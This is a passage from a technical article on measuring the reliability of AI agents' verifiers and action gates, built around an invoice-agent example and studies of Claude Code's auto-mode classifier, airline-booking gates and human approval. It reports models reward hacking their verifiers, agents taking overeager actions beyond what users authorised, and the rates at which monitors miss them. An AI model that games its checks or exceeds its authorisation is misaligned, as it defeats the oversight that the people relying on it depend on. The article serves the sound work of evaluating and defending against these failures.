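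| New requirements | Outputs that used to be correct may now be wrong | New labels for stored outputs |
| Training or searching against the verdicts | The process favours errors that pass | Labels for the outputs that come out of the process |

When a solver improves, the outputs that pass verification can be no more reliable than before. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one verifier's error detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the solvers it checked became stronger. If detection fell by that much while a solver's error rate halved from 20% to 10%, and the verifier still passed 90% of correct outputs, the share of passed outputs that are correct would fall from 91.8% to 90.7%.

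Small changes to a verifier can matter as much as replacing it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which two configurations of one answer-checking library disagreed on 49.9% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Giving the solver new tools changes the mistakes it makes. If the invoice agent gets direct access to the order database, it may stop making copying errors but start reading orders that somebody is still editing, and the old sample contains no errors of that kind.

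*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows that a check calibrated on one type of task can fail on others. The study used seven small open models and set each check's cut-off on grade-school mathematics, using a method that limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It then applied the same cut-offs to science, common-sense and logic questions. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new questions was above the limit, and in none of the 27 where it was below. Typically, accepted answers were wrong 94% as often as all answers, so the check barely reduced the error rate.

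A check can also become outdated while everything else stays the same. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that allow or block an agent's actions. They removed one rule at a time from the checker's copy of the policy to simulate an outdated copy. The checker made the wrong decision in 10.1% of 124,416 possible situations when one rule was missing, but in only 2.3% when another was.

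### Training or searching against a verifier

If an agent produces many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it may select a correct output or an error that the verifier rates highly. Balaji measured this by letting two models generate up to 32 solutions per problem. In three of the four main combinations of model and check, the error rate among accepted answers started below the guaranteed limit and rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times that limit, while in the fourth it hardly changed. Setting the cut-off on answers selected in the same way restored the guarantee, but in three of the four cases the check then accepted 0.5% of answers or fewer on average.

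Training can have a stronger effect because the model learns to produce whatever passes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using another model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then judged the same answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the training verifier, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical verdicts, so a validation done then would have greatly overstated its accuracy on the later answers.

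With a stronger training verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Arunkumar and colleagues also found mixed results when they trained a model to explain why a policy had allowed or blocked an action, a setting where they could calculate the true quality of every answer. One verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, so the model learned to add irrelevant ones. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against a language-model judge in the same setting did no harm.

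Gupta and Joshi explain such differences by arguing that a verifier's error does the most damage when the model can learn to trigger it. In one study they cite, a verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. In another, tests that accepted some wrong programs did not accept more of them over 800 training steps. A verifier's error rate therefore doesn't show how reliable it will remain during training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two fixes removed the same number of verifier errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

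Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from Qwen models, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training against verifiers of agents' work. But *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes one case in which an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the language-model judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

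A company can unintentionally train its agent against its own check. If it fine-tunes the invoice agent on matches that passed, or rewrites the agent's instructions until more matches pass, it reinforces incorrect matches that passed along with correct ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### Assigning a new task to a class

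Before an agent can use a measured reliability, the new task has to be assigned to a class. A fixed rule works best when the classes differ in something visible in the input, such as the number of order numbers on an invoice, which a program can count. The agent solving the task shouldn't classify it, because if it overlooks a second order number, it may both match the invoice wrongly and treat it as a single-order invoice.

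Difficulty is harder to judge from the input. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure before a run with an AUROC of 0.826, using difficulty levels and subject labels that benchmark designers had assigned. They reached only about 0.6 when they used the text of a software issue and the name of its repository. An earlier model that they cite reached 0.786 from the problem statement alone, so the text can predict failure better than their result suggests.

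When the assignment is uncertain, the agent should average over the possibilities. If *q* is the probability that a passed output belongs to the hard class in the earlier example, its reliability is

$$0.98(1-q)+0.70q = 0.98-0.28q$$

Reliability stays above 95% only if *q* is below about 11%. An agent that can't estimate *q* should use the reliability of the worst class the task might plausibly belong to, which here means asking a reviewer. A task that fits no class, such as the first invoice from a foreign supplier, should also go to a reviewer.

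The classifier needs validation too, because it can misclassify hard cases as easy. Suppose the company needs 97% reliability for the easy class. If the classifier puts all 900 easy passes and 33 of the 100 hard ones in that class, its reliability is 97.0%, and a few more hard cases would bring it below the requirement.

The simplest way to validate the classifier and the check together is to label a random sample of the passes that the classifier marks as easy, including any it has misplaced. This measures the reliability the agent will get in practice, but only for the current mix of tasks. If the number of hard tasks doubles, the classifier will misplace about twice as many, and reliability will fall to about 96.1%.

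### Audits and triggers for a new validation

After validation, the company's reviewers see only the matches that the check flags. If the agent makes more mistakes over the following year, and many of the new ones are of a kind that the check can't detect, counting flags would miss those mistakes.

| Per 1,000 matches | At validation | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches | 100 | 150 |
| Wrong matches flagged | 90 | 95 |
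| Correct matches flagged | 90 | 85 |
| **Total flags** | **180** | **180** |
| Wrong matches passed | 10 | 55 |
| **Share of passes that are wrong** | **1.2%** | **6.7%** |

The number of flags hasn't changed, although the company now pays more than five times as many wrong matches. Reviewing every flag wouldn't reveal the problem, because the share of flags that are right has only risen from 50% to 53%. If the agent had stayed the same and the check had begun to miss more errors, the number of flags would have fallen, and the agent would have appeared to be improving.

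The company can find false passes only by reviewing matches that passed. With 500 invoices a month, about 410 matches pass, and reviewing a random tenth of them takes about two hours at three minutes each. Finding one error among these 41 is quite likely even when only 1.2% of passes are wrong, so it is no cause for alarm. If the company investigates only when it finds two or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in eleven while the error rate stays at 1.2%. If the rate rises to 6.7%, the company will notice within the first month 77% of the time and within two months 95% of the time. A rise to 3% would take about three months to notice on average, so a small audit is much better at catching a sudden, large drop in accuracy than a slow decline.

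The company should record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and check with every verdict. When it knows that any of them has changed, it should run a new validation before it lets the changed system pay invoices, without waiting for an audit. It should also investigate if the pass rate changes suddenly, if the number of tasks that the classifier can't place is growing, or if a supplier reports a costly error.

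During a new validation, human reviewers should again check the invoices in the affected class that the verification method passes. If the change affects only invoices in foreign currencies, the company can keep paying the others automatically.

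## Why controlling actions does not show that a check is accurate

So far, the invoice company has checked whether each match is right before it pays. It could also limit what the agent may do, for instance by letting it pay only approved suppliers and sending any payment above a set amount to a manager. A control like this, which allows, blocks or escalates an action before the agent carries it out, is an *action gate*. Gates can prevent a lot of damage, but a team that has one still needs to know how accurate its checks are. The invoice company's gate would allow a small payment to an approved supplier even if the goods never arrived.

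### How an action gate works

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a gate called auto mode, described in the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The gate allows tools on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as file search. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.

Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and either confirms the block or allows the action. The agent gets the reason for a block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or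 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

Auto mode combines three ways of deciding. A *fixed rule* is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A *model classifier* can interpret vague requests, for example by judging whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server, but it can be wrong. *Human approval* leaves the decision to a person, who may know things the rule and the model don't. A fixed rule can also determine when to ask that person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific workflow system with a setting that lets the agent edit the user's workflow and data folders freely but requires the user to confirm changes elsewhere and every workflow submission.

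### The case for gates

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested fixed rules on an agent that handles airline bookings. The airline's policy forbids some changes, but the booking tools make them anyway if the request has the right format. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

Each of the four added gates is a short program that reads the proposed change and the current database. The gates check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. If a gate rejects a change, the agent gets the reason and can make a new plan.

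With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, over 50 tasks with five runs each. In a second experiment with 15 new runs per task, the gain was almost the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

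A rule like this doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The cancellation gate looked up the booking in the database, so the agent handled the request correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them.

Fixed rules can also be exact about what they encode. In Althoubi's command checker, the tests for valid syntax and an existing tool caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the third test, which compares a command's options with an incomplete list taken from help pages.

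Althoubi also built a guard for code edits. Some agents identify the lines they want to replace by number. If the file has since shifted by one line, the edit damages the wrong lines in 99.1% of files, with no error message. The guard searches for the surrounding code and rejects the edit if it can't find a clear match. It let through one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits after such shifts and similar changes, while a much looser matching method applied 98%.

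In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into fixed rules. In airline tasks, the share of the agent's changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Each decision took microseconds. Their rebuilt version of another system, which queries a language model about every change, made simulations take 74% longer on average.

### Fixed rules that encode the wrong thing

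Reddy and colleagues audited their gates by checking whether the correct solution to each task also avoided the change that the gate had blocked.

| Gate | Changes blocked | Blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate runs as reliably as the cancellation gate, but 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a change the task required. In a related test that added a fifth gate, the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

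Rules that a language model drafts have more faults. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for airline tasks and 13% of those for retail tasks. One draft required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools that identify customers, which would have blocked every conversation at the start. Another, drafted for a set of development tasks, would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs.

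Even when a rule works as intended, how much acceptable work it blocks can depend on how someone reads the policy. Under the strict reading that gives the 66.3% figure, the agent made 119 compliant changes without the gate and 113 with it, so the gate blocked almost no acceptable work. Under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation, only 36.8% of the changes made without the gate were violations. That implies about 223 compliant changes without the gate and 113 with it, so the gate would have blocked about half of the acceptable work.

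### What a smaller loss leaves open

The best reason to rely on a gate is that it can reduce the loss from mistakes. Suppose the loss from a bad merge of customer records (*L*) is 99 times the gain from a good one (*B*), and a gate that requires a backup before every merge cuts that loss to nine times the gain. Under the threshold rule, the required pass reliability then falls from 99% to 90%.

The backup does not make the script more accurate. If the solver is wrong 60% of the time, only 60% of the passes from the verifier in the first worked example are correct. An agent that acts on them loses an average of 39*B* per merge without the backup and 3*B* with it. The backup removes more than nine-tenths of the loss, but the agent would still do better not to merge at all. Acting on these passes becomes worthwhile only if *L* falls below 1.5*B*.

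The figure of 9*B* is also correct only if somebody notices each bad merge while the backup is still useful. If one bad merge in ten goes unnoticed and still causes a loss of 99*B*, the average loss per bad merge is 18*B*, and the required reliability rises to 94.7%. The value of being able to undo a mistake therefore depends on a later check that finds the mistake.

Some actions can't be undone even if someone notices at once. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that shows a coding agent what each command changed and lets the agent reverse the damage. On one set of tasks, 21.2% of runs still ended in harm, about the same as the 19.7% with no approval step. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can't recall a credential it has already sent.

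### Wrong answers that no gate stops

A gate can permit an action that rests on a wrong answer. *Think Before You Act* (2026) measures this for customer-service agents, using a gate that turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions about each proposed change. Of 260 labelled changes, 101 were wrong, but 42 of those violated nothing the questions checked, because the questions covered the policy and not what the customer had asked for. A model that answered every question correctly would still allow those 42. If it also allowed all 159 correct changes, 21% of the changes it allowed would be wrong.

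The invoice company's gate has the same gap. If the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order from the same supplier, the payment can still go through because the supplier is approved and the amount may be under the limit.

Other errors never reach a gate because the agent only says or writes something. Yu and colleagues' gate does not cover policies about what an agent may say, and auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a check by the classifier. If the invoice agent wrongly tells an accountant that an order arrived in full, the accountant may pay for missing goods. If the agent saves the same claim in a note, it may repeat the mistake on every later invoice for that order.

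A gate may also lack the information needed to judge an answer. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier because they can contain hostile instructions. As a result, when the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't distinguish a job number found in a search from one the agent made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against those instructions.

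Teams sometimes make the agent's own check a condition of the gate, for example by allowing payment only when a match has passed. When the check is wrong, the gate can then allow or block the wrong action. In the invoice example, even if a payment rule that relies on self-critique were enforced perfectly, 4.7% of the matches paid would still be wrong. A rule that requires the customer's confirmation has a similar weakness, because customers can only confirm the change as the agent describes it.

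### Auto mode on different types of action

A classifier that allows or blocks actions is a verifier, so a team needs to know how often it wrongly allows and how often it wrongly blocks each type of action. In March 2026, Anthropic reported three results for auto mode.

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' use | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
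| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. If the 17% miss rate for overeager actions means 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. (Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since the first stage's miss rate of 6.6% isn't a whole number of misses out of 52.) The interval for the miss rate on data leaks is about 4% to 7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of about 6%, roughly a third of the rate for overeager actions.

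The true miss rate for overeager actions may be higher than 17%. The 52 examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these examples to tune the first stage and to compare designs, so they aren't an independent test.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The synthetic data leaks probably required less judgement about consent, which may be why the classifier missed fewer of them.

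The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is overeager (Anthropic doesn't give the rate), the second stage prevents about 780 wrongful blocks for every extra miss. A wrongful block usually just means the agent has to try again, so this is a good trade-off for routine coding, but it would be a bad one if a single miss could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

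Wu and colleagues found much larger differences between types of task. They ran auto mode on two sets of tasks, with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their figures don't measure the version Anthropic offers.

| | Harm in first set | Harm in second set |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode with substitute classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Gate that sees a command's effects | 6.7% | 7.8% |

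In the second set, the harm came from code that a command ran, so the same command could be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Wu and colleagues' gate, in the last row, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then shows a language model what changed. The same model wrongly blocked commands in 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks without that evidence, and in 1.0% with it.

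A gate's settings can matter as much as its design. *Parallax* (2026) reports that one gate wrongly blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 in its strictest. Fourteen of those 18 errors came from a classifier that had been trained to recognise malicious instructions in text but was used on agents' actions. Even blocking none of 50 is weak evidence that a gate rarely blocks legitimate actions, because a gate that wrongly blocks 5% of them would have the same result about 8% of the time.

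### Human approval as a check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that compared the classifier with people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

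The published counts also show how often the two agreed.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If auto mode had screened the commands first, a person would have had to catch the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. The testers rejected only 6 of those, or about 5%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 2% to 11%. A company that planned its human review using the testers' overall rejection rate of 13.6% would probably overestimate how many dangerous commands its reviewers would catch. Fatigue matters too, because the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

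These results favour Anthropic's product, and Anthropic commissioned the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless requests. A manager who approves three large payments a day might do far better than a tester who has just clicked through 50 routine prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, which suggests people examine some decisions more carefully than others.

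The 89% doesn't show that the classifier improved after March, because the commands were different. Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier during its testing, which lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

A high approval rate is also poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends extending an agent's authority one type of action at a time. It cites a practitioner's proposal to do so once people approve about 95% of actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that cut-off. Suppose one action in ten is wrong, and reviewers approve every correct action but catch only 13.6% of the wrong ones. They would still approve 98.6% of all actions, above the cut-off.

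By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise, so for most users the relevant error rates are now the classifier's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a company that does so needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

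### What happens after a block

Blocking a wrong action doesn't give the agent a right one. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues tested, the gate repeatedly blocked the same forbidden change, and the agent failed in all five runs. Across the benchmark, 58% of GPT-4o-mini's runs still failed with the gates in place.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations. Two small open models handled airline and retail requests, with and without a second copy of the same model checking each proposed action against the policy. The version with the check also had a separate planning step. An audit determined which completed tasks involved a violation, such as changing a booking without first identifying the customer.

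| Model and tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed, with gate | Completed safely, no gate | Completed safely, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The gate barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and safe completions stayed below 5%. When the gate blocked an action, the agents seldom found an acceptable alternative. The versions with a gate also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Stronger agents would probably recover more often, so these figures are mainly evidence about weak agents.

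Sah and colleagues report that the gate intercepted up to 94% of violations, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Yet their audit found that the agent had made up customer or order numbers in 93.7% of that model's retail conversations. The gate and the audit presumably counted different things. If so, the 94% mostly describes violations that the gate could detect, and the gate would have caught a far smaller share of the violations found by the audit.

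Even when a gate raises an agent's success rate, its verdicts may not be the reason. *Think Before You Act* compares its gate with one that sends actions back at random. With an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, both gates raised the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, so the chance to reconsider was enough to produce the whole gain. With GPT-4.1, the verdicts did matter: sending every change back once raised the share only from 26% to 28%, while the real gate raised it to 40%. These figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks, but without the random comparison, a team could easily have mistaken the first result for evidence that the gate was accurate.

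### What gates and validation each contribute

In the threshold rule, a gate mainly lowers *L*, while validation estimates the pass reliability. Lowering *L* reduces the sample size that validation needs. With the backup, the team has to show that at most 10% of passes are wrong instead of at most 1%, so the smallest sufficient sample falls from 299 error-free passes to 29.

A gate can also prevent disasters too rare to appear in a labelled sample. A rule that forbids deleting tables can stop every script that would wipe the customer table, if it covers every way a script could do so. The rule works just as well on a type of task the team has never tested.

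Validation covers the actions that the gate permits and the reports and notes that never reach it. It also shows whether the gate's verdicts can be trusted, provided the team labels a sample of both allowed and blocked actions.

For the merge script, the team could start by requiring a backup, forbidding table deletions and limiting the number of records per run. It could then take a random sample of the scripts that pass the agent's check and label each one correct or incorrect. If only 80% are correct and an incorrect script causes a loss of 9*B*, the agent still shouldn't run the scripts that pass on its own. The team would have to get the loss below 4*B*, find a better check, or have a person review the scripts.
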